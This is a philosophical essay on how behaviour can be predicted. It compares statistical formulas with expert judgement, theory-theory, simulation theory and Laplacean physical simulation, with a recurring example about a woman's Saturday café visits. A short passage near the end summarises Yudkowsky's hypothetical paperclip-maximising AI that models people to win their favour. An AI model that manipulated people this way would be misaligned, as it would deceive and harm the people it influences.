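Adam Morton goes further in *Folk psychology does not exist*, where he doubts that folk psychology is one thing. He describes a loose bundle of abilities, such as sensing danger, coordinating with a dance partner and catching someone's mood. Many also have uses unrelated to minds. For example, the ability to tell which strangers are dangerous may rely on processes that also warn us about fierce dogs and landslides. Our vocabulary of belief and desire holds the bundle together, but Morton thinks we usually predict mostly by using the other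 abilities. You might expect a woman who likes scenery to go downtown by train because the view is better than from the bus. But you have already ruled out, without noticing and for reasons unrelated to her love of scenery, that she will cycle, hitchhike or run.

In *Folk Psychology*, Morton adds that a person's beliefs and desires are compatible with too many acts to settle which one she will choose. Someone who wants a small coffee and has the coins for a machine that sells only large ones might buy one and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait for somebody else to buy one and offer to pay for half. Her beliefs and desires would make sense of any of these. Morton thinks that people narrow the options largely by using their own reasoning as a guide, so his argument supports simulation at least as much as statistics. He also notes that people dislike unpredictable behaviour and sometimes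 punish it, which teaches everyone to act in ways that others can anticipate. If so, some of the regularities that statistical predictors rely on exist because people enforce them.

### Formulas against experts

Everyday impressions are a poor test of any of these methods because, as Andrews notes, people remember their successful predictions and reinterpret events to fit the failed ones. A fair comparison needs written forecasts, which psychologists and sociologists have been collecting for about a century.

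The best-known collection of evidence is Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the two methods the book compares. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the facts informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a forecast. Meehl asked which method is more accurate when both use the same data to predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur.

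The earliest study Recht (2025) found for *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* was about parole in Illinois. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

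Burgess also compared his sums with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, against 86% for the sums. When they predicted a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, against 51% for the sums. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the sums gave a forecast for everyone.

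Later studies have mostly reached the same conclusion. William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons in 2000. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, statistics did better in 52% of 48 comparisons, the two methods were about equal in 38%, and the clinicians did better in 10%. Experts rarely did better, but the two methods tied often enough that the usual claim that formulas beat experts is a little too strong.

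The formulas don't even need carefully chosen weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared four kinds of linear formula, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. The first used the weights that best fitted past outcomes, and the second used those that best reproduced the experts' own predictions. The third gave every fact the same weight. The fourth used random weights with the right signs, so that better test scores always raised the forecast. The figures below are correlations with actual outcomes. Those for the best-fitting weights come from cases that the researchers had not used to choose the weights.

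| Outcome | Experts | Weights copied from experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

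The "experts" who predicted grades were themselves graduate students, and only 23 of the 111 students in the last row had ratings from the admissions committee that Dawes could use. All the correlations are fairly low, and even 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variance in grades.

### Why formulas win

One reason is that a formula gives the same forecast whenever it receives the same facts, while an expert's forecast also varies with mood, fatigue and the previous case. The copied weights isolate the effect of consistency because they contain no information about outcomes that the experts lacked. They still did better than the experts in all four rows.

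Some researchers took this as a sign that the copies distilled the experts' wisdom. Dawes tested the idea with the random weights, which did about as well as the copies or better. The experts apparently knew whether each fact counted for or against an outcome, but little more about how to weigh it.

People also weigh predictors badly. Suppose one applicant has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the exam and have averages between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant leads by 70 points on the exam, or 23% of the range, and the second leads by 0.4 in grade average, or 40% of the range. If the two measures are weighted equally on this rough scale, the second applicant ranks higher, but few committee members do even this much arithmetic.

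The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80. Weights chosen to best fit past cases can also fit chance patterns in those cases. Dawes says that such weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The table is consistent with this, since the fitted weights did much better than equal weights on the diagnoses (861 patients and 11 variables) and worse on the grades (90 students and 10 variables).

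Recht gives a more general reason, which is that the contest favours statistics by design. Suppose that the judges of the contest score each forecast *p* by the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Everyone with the same recorded facts *x* gets the same forecast. If the event happens to a fraction *q* of them, the average score for the group is

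*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's own rate. For Anna, *q* is 0.9, and forecasting 0.9 every week gives an average of 0.09. A forecaster who wavers between 0.8 and 1.0 averages 0.10 unless the wavering tracks what she actually does.

The proof uses the rate among the people the contest will score, and nobody knows that rate in advance. Past rates are a good substitute only while people keep behaving as before, and Recht notes that many formulas become outdated within a few years. The proof also requires a short list of outcomes, and facts that someone has recorded in a standard form. Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

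All the experts in these contests had the concepts of belief and desire, but that was not enough for them to win. However, most of the forecasts concerned distant outcomes, such as a student's grades or a prisoner's conduct after release, and nobody can list the beliefs a student will have during next spring's exams. Belief-desire reasoning should do best when the predictor has just learned something specific about the agent, and standard forms rarely record that kind of information.

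### The broken leg

Meehl illustrated this difficulty with an invented case. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so it still gives 90%, but any clinician who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to almost zero. Anna's version B has the same structure, with a text message in place of the broken leg.

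Meehl accepted that the clinician would be right about Glotz, but he denied that clinicians should therefore override the formula whenever a case strikes them as special. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", because any clinician can feel sure that a patient is different, and the only way to test that feeling is to count how often it has been right.

Only strong evidence justifies overriding the formula when the forecast must be yes or no. Anna stays away on 10% of Saturdays, so the odds of her staying away are 1 to 9. Suppose a friend has a hunch that she won't come, and such hunches are five times as common before her absences as before her visits. The odds rise to 5 to 9, or a 36% chance that she stays away. This helps someone giving probabilities, but a forecaster who has to answer yes or no should still say that she will come. To change that answer, the evidence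 must be more than nine times as common before absences as before visits. A text about the closure easily meets this threshold, and a broken leg would too, but most hunches don't.

Economists have since measured how well real overrides perform. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, based on the risk that the defendant would miss court or face arrest for a new crime. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

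Comparing the judges with the algorithm is hard because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released show roughly how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

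Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently by using facts that it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight than the other judges on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

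Other studies have mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and another in which many doctors' departures from heart-treatment guidelines were no better than random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more. So some experts can spot real exceptions to a rule, but most see exceptions far too often.

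A larger table could also include the facts that helped the better judges, such as whether a defendant could afford bail. A defender of statistics will say the same about Glotz's leg. But the list of possible obstacles has no obvious end. Suppose a thousand different things could keep Anna at home, from jury duty to a burst pipe, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening on any Saturday. At least one of them will happen on about one Saturday in 20, but Anna would have to wait 385 years, on average, for a particular one, so her own record will never cover them all. The predictor can use other people's records too, but then has to decide which people and which occasions are relevant to Anna.

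### Which class Anna belongs to

Anna went to the café on 90% of her past 50 Saturdays. Suppose that ten of those Saturdays were rainy, that she went on only six of the ten, and that it is raining today. Suppose also that only 5% of people who hear that their destination has closed go anyway. In version B, today belongs to all three classes, which give forecasts of 90%, 60% and 5%. The frequencies alone don't determine which forecast to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem.

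The psychologist Gordon Allport made a more radical objection in 1942, which Recht quotes. Allport wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he is certain to offend again or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered objections of this kind by arguing that if each patient were really unique, doctors couldn't learn from experience either, since they too choose treatments based on what they have seen happen to other patients. Hill's reply shows that everyone needs reference classes, but it doesn't show how to choose them.

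Recht's proof does not help in choosing which facts to record, because it applies only after that choice has been made. It shows that the best forecast is the rate among people with the same recorded facts, whatever those facts are. Anna's group therefore depends on whether the record includes the weather or who received which message.

A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrower classes fit the case better but contain fewer examples, and the narrowest contains only today. Statisticians often compromise by blending the classes. They might treat Anna's overall rate as ten extra rainy Saturdays, which gives (6 + 9) / (10 + 10), or 75%. They can then use held-back Saturdays to test whether ten was a good number, or whether rain matters at all.

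So a program can choose among reference classes by checking which have predicted best. It doesn't need a concept of belief to find that "received a message about a closure" is a more useful class than "it is raining". But it can choose only among the classes it can consider, and a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows that past success alone cannot settle the choice.

### Goodman's "grue"

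In 1955 Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody has examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it by then. Every emerald examined before that date is green, so it is also grue. The same observations therefore seem to support two predictions about emeralds dug up later, that they will be green and that they will be blue.

The puzzle applies to Anna too. Say that she "caffs" on a Saturday before today if she goes to the café, and on a Saturday from today onward if she stays at home. She has caffed on 45 of the last 50 Saturdays. If that pattern continues, there is a 90% chance that she will caff today, and so a 90% chance that she will stay at home. Testing on held-back Saturdays can't distinguish this pattern from the pattern of going to the café, because those Saturdays all came before today, when going and caffing were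 the same thing.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. Goodman gave this reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because it mentions a date, and the same reply applies to "caff". In a language whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would have to mention a date. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and not "grue", in many past predictions.

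Goodman's puzzle shows that a predictor must treat some cases as more alike than others before it can learn from data. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias. If entrenched words express concepts, Goodman's solution might seem to show something stronger, that statistics depends on concepts. But an inductive bias can be very simple. A program might compare today with past Saturdays by temperature, rainfall and time of day, and average what Anna did on the five most similar ones. Its measure of similarity excludes caffing because it ignores the date. Somebody has to supply the measure or a method for learning it, but the program can't recombine the measure's parts into new thoughts, and nobody would say that the program has the concept of a café.

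Animals and people also have biases of this sort, such as the one that makes English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds. So the grue argument shows that prediction needs concepts only in the weakest, tracking sense.

The bias does have to suit the task, and Anna's three versions make that difficult. To get all three right, a program needs a measure on which A and C are similar and B is different, so the measure has to reflect whether the news reached Anna. Across many people and many kinds of news, such a measure would come close to sorting cases by what people believe. A program might learn it simply because it reduces errors, and so might end up with something that functions much like the concept of belief without its designers having to supply that concept.

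### Who chooses the variables

The record of formulas against experts has a weakness as evidence that prediction doesn't require concepts, because people with concepts chose the variables. Burgess, for example, decided that it mattered whether a prisoner had ever held a job. Dawes fully accepts this point. He thinks people are good at picking out the relevant facts and knowing whether each makes an outcome more or less likely, but bad at combining them.

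In one of his examples, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

In another example, a physician asked Dawes whether he could predict how well the physician and his wife got along. Dawes immediately thought of a formula, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. Among 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy ones fought more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy ones did. The arithmetic is trivial, so all the skill was in knowing what to count. These contests therefore show that once people have used their concepts to describe the cases, a formula can predict from those descriptions at least as well as an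 expert, but not that a predictor can do without human concepts.

Proponents reply that machines no longer need people to pick the variables. When Meehl looked back on his book in 1986, computers could barely recognise printed characters. Today, as Recht notes, language models can process detailed health records. A large neural network learns which features of its input help to reduce its errors, and behavioural foundation models such as Oh and Gobet's learn from people's choices in the same way.

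This answers the objection for variables that people choose by hand, but language models are a harder case. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people believe and want. Even if nobody gave such a model the concept of belief, much of its training data was written by people using that concept.

A cleaner example would be a system that learned only from recordings of what people did, where they were and which messages reached their phones. Someone would still have to choose what to record and what counts as turning up at the café, but that is much less help than a list of 21 factors. The system's main handicap would be how much data it needed. To tell version B from version C, it would have to learn from many cases in which news reached one person and not another. One of Anna's neighbours, who has never known the café to close, can tell them apart straight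 away, perhaps by imagining what he would do in her place.

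## The case for using one's own mind as a model

If the neighbour uses mental simulation, he needs a mind like Anna's but no record of her Saturdays. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people mostly predict one another in this way, and Alvin Goldman took up the idea in 1989. Their view, simulation theory, became the main rival to theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces its roots to what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy.

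### How mental simulation works

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology: Simulation or Tacit Theory?*, explain the idea with an analogy, although they reject the theory. An engineer can predict how a new plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory, or by building a model and watching it in a wind tunnel. Merely imagining the wind tunnel is no substitute, because an imagined plane does only what the engineer already knows a plane would do. But someone who wants to predict a person has a real human mind available to experiment on. The experiment has four steps:

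1. Set up pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's.
2. Feed them into one's own decision-making system, after disconnecting it from the systems that move the body. Simulation theorists call this running it "off-line".
3. Let the system reach a decision, as it would with real beliefs and desires.
4. Expect the other person to make that decision, instead of acting on it oneself.

*The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies 1994) quotes Gordon's first example at length. In it, Gordon predicts his own behavior by imagining that he hears footsteps in the basement and asking, "What shall I do now?" Only the footsteps are pretend. He really believes that such a sound would probably mean an intruder, and he really would find an intruder awful, so both facts shape the pretend decision as they would a real one.

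To predict someone else, the simulator starts with his own view and changes whatever is different for the other person. In version C the neighbour knows that the café is closed, so he has to keep that knowledge out of the pretend decision. A simulator may also have to adjust for character. If he is sure that anyone sensible would vote for one candidate, but an acquaintance's remarks and habits suggest that the acquaintance would not, he can try to get into that person's character, as an actor would, and imagine voting again.

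Other mental processes might run off-line too. The psychologist Paul Harris suggested that when English speakers predict which sentences others will find ungrammatical, they just ask themselves whether the sentences sound right. Even Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996), find this plausible, though they doubt that people predict decisions in a similar way.

### Whether a simulator needs the concept of belief

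The three founders disagree about how much a simulator has to know about minds. In Goldman's version, the neighbour simulates Anna and reaches a pretend decision to go to the café. He then looks inward, recognises this state as a decision, and judges that Anna has decided to go. He needs the concept of a decision to make this judgement, and the concept of belief to work out what she believes. Goldman thinks people get these concepts by noticing what their own mental states are like. His simulator therefore has mental-state concepts without the network of laws that, for theory-theorists, gives those concepts their meaning.

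Gordon thinks the neighbour usually doesn't need to look inward. The neighbour imagines being Anna, rather than imagining himself in her situation, so "I" now refers to her. To find out whether she believes that the café is open, he stays in the role and asks whether the café is open. Gordon took this from Gareth Evans, who had noticed that people answer questions about their own beliefs by considering the world. If you ask someone whether he believes that Neptune has rings, he will think about Neptune, not about his own mind. If Gordon is right, the neighbour can predict what Anna will do by thinking about coffee, cafés and Saturdays, without needing the concept of belief.

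Peter Carruthers objects that this method has a narrow range. It may work for beliefs, but it is hard to see which question about the world would tell someone what he intends, fears or wonders. Heal objects that people also use the concept of belief in more complicated thoughts, such as "If Anna believes the café is shut, she will stay at home." Gordon can handle this example by imagining being Anna in a world where the café is shut and then deciding what to do. But according to Davies, Gordon admits that this solution doesn't cover every thought of this kind.

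Version C also raises the question of how the neighbour knows what to leave out. Gordon can say that the neighbour simply removes the closure from the world as Anna finds it. A theory-theorist will reply that removing it because the text went to her brother already means treating Anna as ignorant. Gordon's description seems good enough for one person and one missing fact, but it is less convincing when the neighbour has to keep track of what the brother thinks Anna knows, which would require simulating the brother simulating Anna.

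Heal's position lies between the other two. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), she grants that people have general concepts such as belief, desire and perception, and that they know general truths, for example that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thinks these truths are far too general to determine what follows from a particular set of thoughts. Suppose Anna finds a note on the café door that says "Back in ten minutes", and the note is wet from last night's rain. To predict what Anna will conclude, a neighbour has to think about notes, rain and café owners, just as Anna does.

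Heal also limits simulation to cases where one thought makes sense of the next. If someone wants sushi and believes he can order it from a certain restaurant, we can simulate his decision to call. If he has taken an unfamiliar drug, we need information about what the drug does to people.

On Gordon's version of simulation theory, a predictor with a human mind can often do without mental-state concepts. On Goldman's and Heal's versions, the predictor needs those concepts, but far fewer principles about how mental states interact than theory-theorists suppose. All three versions require concepts of ordinary things such as cafés and text messages.

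### The argument from economy

The main argument for simulation is that it requires little extra learning or storage. People already have a system that turns beliefs and desires into decisions, and other people's systems work in much the same way. Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, asks why a brain would acquire and store a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. He compares simulation to video compression. Each frame of a film is nearly the same as the one before, so a compression program stores only the changes. Similarly, a person simulating someone else can treat their own view of the world as a first guess at the other person's and store only the corrections.

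We expect a walker to go round a puddle in her path. Gordon thinks he is more likely to predict this by projecting his own dislike of wet feet than by applying a rule, learned from watching others, that people avoid puddles. He also has no rule for a runner who finds a puddle on the track during a hundred-metre sprint. He has to weigh his own competing desires, and his prediction depends on whether it is a practice run or a real race.

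This is an advantage over the frequency count, which could not handle the many rare obstacles. The neighbour can imagine water coming through his own ceiling and find that he no longer cares about coffee, even if he has never seen anyone's pipes burst on a Saturday morning. Anyone who can think sensibly about burst pipes already picks out the relevant facts in practice. A theory would have to specify which of countless background facts matter in each situation, and Heal points out that researchers have found this extremely hard to write down.

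Gordon argues that, in inverse planning, the brain could run its own planning system backwards instead of a model of one. He notes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum accepted in 2009 that this would fit their data equally well. The close match in the maze experiments therefore doesn't show that people use a theory.

Critics accept that evolution often puts old equipment to new uses. Nichols and colleagues mention the black heron, which uses its wings both to fly and to shade the water so that it can see fish. However, the argument from economy shows only that predicting people by simulation would require little new equipment, not that people do it. It also leaves out the effort of keeping one's own beliefs and tastes out of the pretend decision. The mistakes people make provide better evidence.

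### The argument from error

Someone who predicts from a theory will go wrong wherever the theory has a gap. A simulator's ignorance of psychology shouldn't matter, because his own mind has the same quirks as everyone else's whether or not he has heard of them. According to Nichols and colleagues, simulators can make systematic mistakes only if their decision-making differs from the target's or they give it the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. If people mispredict a quirk they share, and neither explanation is plausible, they are probably relying on a theory.

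Stich and Nichols based their test on an effect that the psychologist Ellen Langer had reported in 1975. Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool to office workers a few days before the Super Bowl and let only some of them choose their ticket. When she offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. Stich and Nichols described this experiment to a group of students, who predicted no significant difference.

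Harris and Goldman replied that the students had probably used the wrong pretend inputs. The office workers each experienced only one condition and had owned their tickets for days. The students heard about both conditions and made their predictions a minute or two later. Stich and Nichols accepted this criticism and, with two colleagues, designed a better test.

Researchers told 30 people that they could win $30 in a lottery. They handed half of them a ticket and let the other half pick one of three. All the participants then spent about five minutes judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical, before naming a price at which they would sell the ticket back. The researchers also filmed an actor going through the procedure, once for each condition, and showed each film to a different group of observers, 77 in all. The observers predicted the price that the person in the film would ask.

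| Average price | No choice of ticket | Choice of ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Asked by ticket holders | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Predicted by observers | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Predicted, leaving out answers above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. After the researchers excluded the highest answers, the observers predicted a gap in the right direction, but of $1.15 instead of $4.69. The observers also predicted the actor's grammar judgements, and 84% of these predictions matched the researchers' view of the sentences.

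Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues then tried and failed to reproduce Langer's effect, which raised the possibility that it didn't exist. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* that the effect might depend on culture, since the new participants were presumably Austrian. They also argued that their case didn't depend on how easy the effect was to produce, because their own ticket holders had shown it and their observers had failed to predict it. This second reply is weak, because the observers never saw those ticket holders, only an actor following the same procedure. If the difference between two groups of 15 people was a fluke, the observers who predicted no difference were right.

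Another study that Nichols and colleagues cite is harder to dismiss. It concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something once one owns it. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed a university class a mug with the school's logo. About half the students had to imagine owning it and say, for 40 amounts from 25 cents to $10, whether they would keep the mug or take the money. Everyone then received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students predicted that they would part with the mug for $3.73 on average but then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46.

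These students were predicting themselves a few minutes ahead, so a difference in decision-making can't explain the error, which leaves the pretend inputs. A simulation theorist can say that imagining ownership doesn't produce the attachment that comes with a real mug. Nichols and colleagues answer that if pretence fails in such a simple case, it is a mystery why our everyday predictions succeed. This may be less of a mystery than they think, because most everyday predictions depend on facts that are easy to pretend, such as whether a café is open, while attachment to a mug may be a feeling that imagination reproduces badly.

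Still, simulation theorists could blame any mistake on wrong inputs unless they say in advance what people can't pretend. Heal's restriction partly does this. Picking a lottery ticket oneself is no reason to think it is worth more, so on her view nobody should expect simulation to reveal the effect. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call this restriction unprincipled. It still seems useful for forecasting, because it implies that people shouldn't trust their imagination about influences that aren't reasons. In the mug case, a record of past sales or knowledge of the study would give a better forecast than imagination.

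Other mistakes count in favour of simulation. People often assume that others know what they themselves know, an error called the curse of knowledge. A neighbour who has walked past the closed café may expect Anna to stay at home in version A, although nobody has told her it is closed. One would expect this mistake if he were simulating her and mixed his own belief with the pretend ones.

Some evidence also comes from illness, though it concerns recognising feelings rather than predicting actions. People with Huntington's disease often have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, even when their eyesight and knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still recognise disgust from other visual signs. Luca Barlassina, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation, concludes that people use their own capacity for disgust to read faces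 but also rely on a theory.

According to the same entry, most researchers now accept a mixture of this kind, although they disagree on the proportions. Stich and Nichols go further and argue that so many different processes are called "simulation" that it isn't useful to ask which side is right.

### Whether simulation is a theory in disguise

Dennett doubted that simulation was a separate method. In 1987 he imagined pretending to be a suspension bridge and wondering what he would do when the wind blew. His answer would depend entirely on what he knew about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble each other in ways they don't resemble bridges, so one person's reasoning can stand in for another's without any knowledge of how reasoning works.

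Frank Jackson objected that someone who predicts others by simulating them must assume that people are alike, which is itself a small theory. But simulation can work without that assumption, as long as people are in fact alike.

The more serious form of the worry depends on what it means to know a theory without being aware of it. On Davies's account, a person tacitly knows a theory if something inside him links his starting points to his conclusions in the same pattern as the theory's principles would. Suppose the neighbour imagines "I want coffee" and "I believe the café is open" and arrives at "I intend to go". His decision-making system has linked the same thoughts that Churchland's law about wanting and believing links, so it seems to contain that law.

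Davies tries to avoid this result by saying that the neighbour should imagine that the café is open, not that he believes it is open. His decision-making system then processes thoughts about a café, and a mechanism that links such thoughts doesn't contain a theory about minds.

Heal thinks this is not enough, because the neighbour still begins with a thought about what Anna believes and ends with one about what she will do. Heal imagines someone who can disconnect his own heart and run tests on it. When he is told that a man has climbed three flights of stairs, he gives his heart the right inputs and predicts that the man's pulse will rise to 120. His heart links questions to answers in the same pattern as a good theory of hearts, so he tacitly knows such a theory on Davies's definition. By the same reasoning, a disconnected mind would be a tacit theory of minds.

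Heal's own solution is to ask whether a person could think about other people's thoughts without being able to think about what those thoughts are about, rather than to ask about hidden mechanisms. Theory-theorists have to accept that this is possible, because they treat knowledge of minds as a separate body of knowledge. Heal denies it. Someone who knows nothing about interest rates can't work out what a banker will conclude about them, however much he knows about beliefs in general. If thinking about thoughts is an extension of thinking about the world, it can't also be a separate theory, whatever definition of tacit knowledge we use.

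This makes the disagreement genuine, but it doesn't prove Heal right. She suspects that no theory humans could know would specify in detail what follows from any given set of beliefs, but she admits she hasn't shown this. For someone who only wants a forecast, it makes little difference whether we call a disconnected mind a theory. It matters more that the method works only for a predictor with the right kind of mind.

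### Likeness between predictor and target

Goldman stated the conditions for successful simulation in 1989. The simulator's process must be the same as the target's, or similar in the ways that matter, and both must start from similar states. The simulator doesn't need to know what the process is.

The inverse-planning forecasts for version B show how an imperfect likeness between predictor and agent affects a prediction. A neighbour who loves walking, and doesn't correct for this, will put Anna's chance of going at 0.28 when it is really 0.12. He will still correctly predict that she will probably stay at home, but with too little confidence.

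Shaun Gallagher objects that people's motives and beliefs are too diverse for simulation to be a reliable guide. The usual answer is that people differ much less in how they see and reason than in what they want and believe. Two people looking at the same scene, for example, will almost always see the same things. Where people do differ, the simulator needs information about the target to know what corrections to make. The less the target resembles him, the more his prediction depends on this information, and in the case of Dennett's bridge it depends on it entirely.

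A machine that works very differently from a human brain would therefore gain little by asking what it would do in Anna's place. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that it wouldn't need to. In his view, humans predict other minds by making their own brains behave similarly, because brains are too complex for anyone to work out from scratch in a lifetime. But an AI could keep its model of a person separate from its own goals and beliefs, perhaps using different algorithms from its own. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could predict how people will react to its actions, and use this to win their favour, without sharing any of their feelings.

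This is a plausible argument that prediction doesn't require likeness, but it doesn't explain how the machine would get its model. People are born with most of the mechanism they use to simulate each other. A machine without it would need data or computation instead, and Yudkowsky's own point about the complexity of brains suggests that it could need a great deal of both. But it might avoid some human mistakes. A separate model could include the endowment effect from the start, and what the machine knew about the café would be less likely to affect its forecast for Anna.

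If Heal is right, even this machine would have to understand notes, rain and cafés to predict what Anna will conclude from a wet note on a café door. Language models are hard to classify here, because they are built very differently from brains but learn from human writing and can answer questions as a given person would. Yudkowsky also leaves open what the separate model would contain. It might use concepts such as belief or, at the other extreme, compute the states of a person's brain one at a time.

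## The case for exhaustive simulation, and its limits

A machine could predict what Anna will do by computing the states of her brain one after another, without a record of her Saturdays or a mind like hers. The idea goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole future from them. Anna's walk to the café is also a movement of particles, and physics determines how particles move, or at least how probable each movement is. Anyone who knew her exact physical state and surroundings, and could calculate without limit, could therefore forecast the walk without considering what she believes.

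This predictor would get all three versions of the café story right. In version B, light from the phone screen reaches Anna's eyes and changes her brain, and in version C it doesn't. The same laws apply in every case, so the simulation would also cover the flat battery, the poster and the burst pipe, and no case would be out-of-distribution.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this advantage with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary may copy the writer's style and opinions, but it will probably make up an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. The report uses "emulation" only for a model that gets the right outputs by reproducing the brain's own causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. An emulation would either contain the memory or answer that it had none.

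### Martians who know only physics

Robert Nozick used a predictor of this kind to object to Dennett's intentional stance. In Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs if this stance reliably predicts behaviour that we couldn't predict otherwise. Nozick asked him to imagine Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. Dennett writes that these Martians see Wall Street only as clouds of subatomic particles, from which they calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. They never need to suppose that anyone believes anything. It then seems that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are too limited to do the physics.

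Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. The market would have reacted in the same way if he had used a different finger or different words, or if someone else had made the call. If the Martians don't see that all these movements amount to the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, nobody understands an engine without realising that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

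Dennett then has a Martian compete with an Earthling who overhears Mrs Gardner's phone call about the wine and the boss. Both correctly predict who and what will arrive, but the Earthling needs only the call. The Martian has to work out everything that happens on the way, including that the driver slows down five miles from the house and avoids a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how he knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

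Dennett points out a flaw in this story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so it must already think of him as someone who has opinions and wants to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to see us as believers but couldn't lack the concept of belief, because beings who theorise and communicate must apply it to themselves. This may be true of Martians who make bets, but an exhaustive simulator could just be a machine that solves equations and prints the results.

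In *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue that the Martian's puzzlement has little to do with minds. A person who sees that nothing on a slope could stop a rock can predict that the rock will cross a line halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate the rock's path bounce by bounce would find this prediction just as miraculous, although rocks have no beliefs. In both cases the Martian cannot reason backwards from where something will end up to what it will do on the way.

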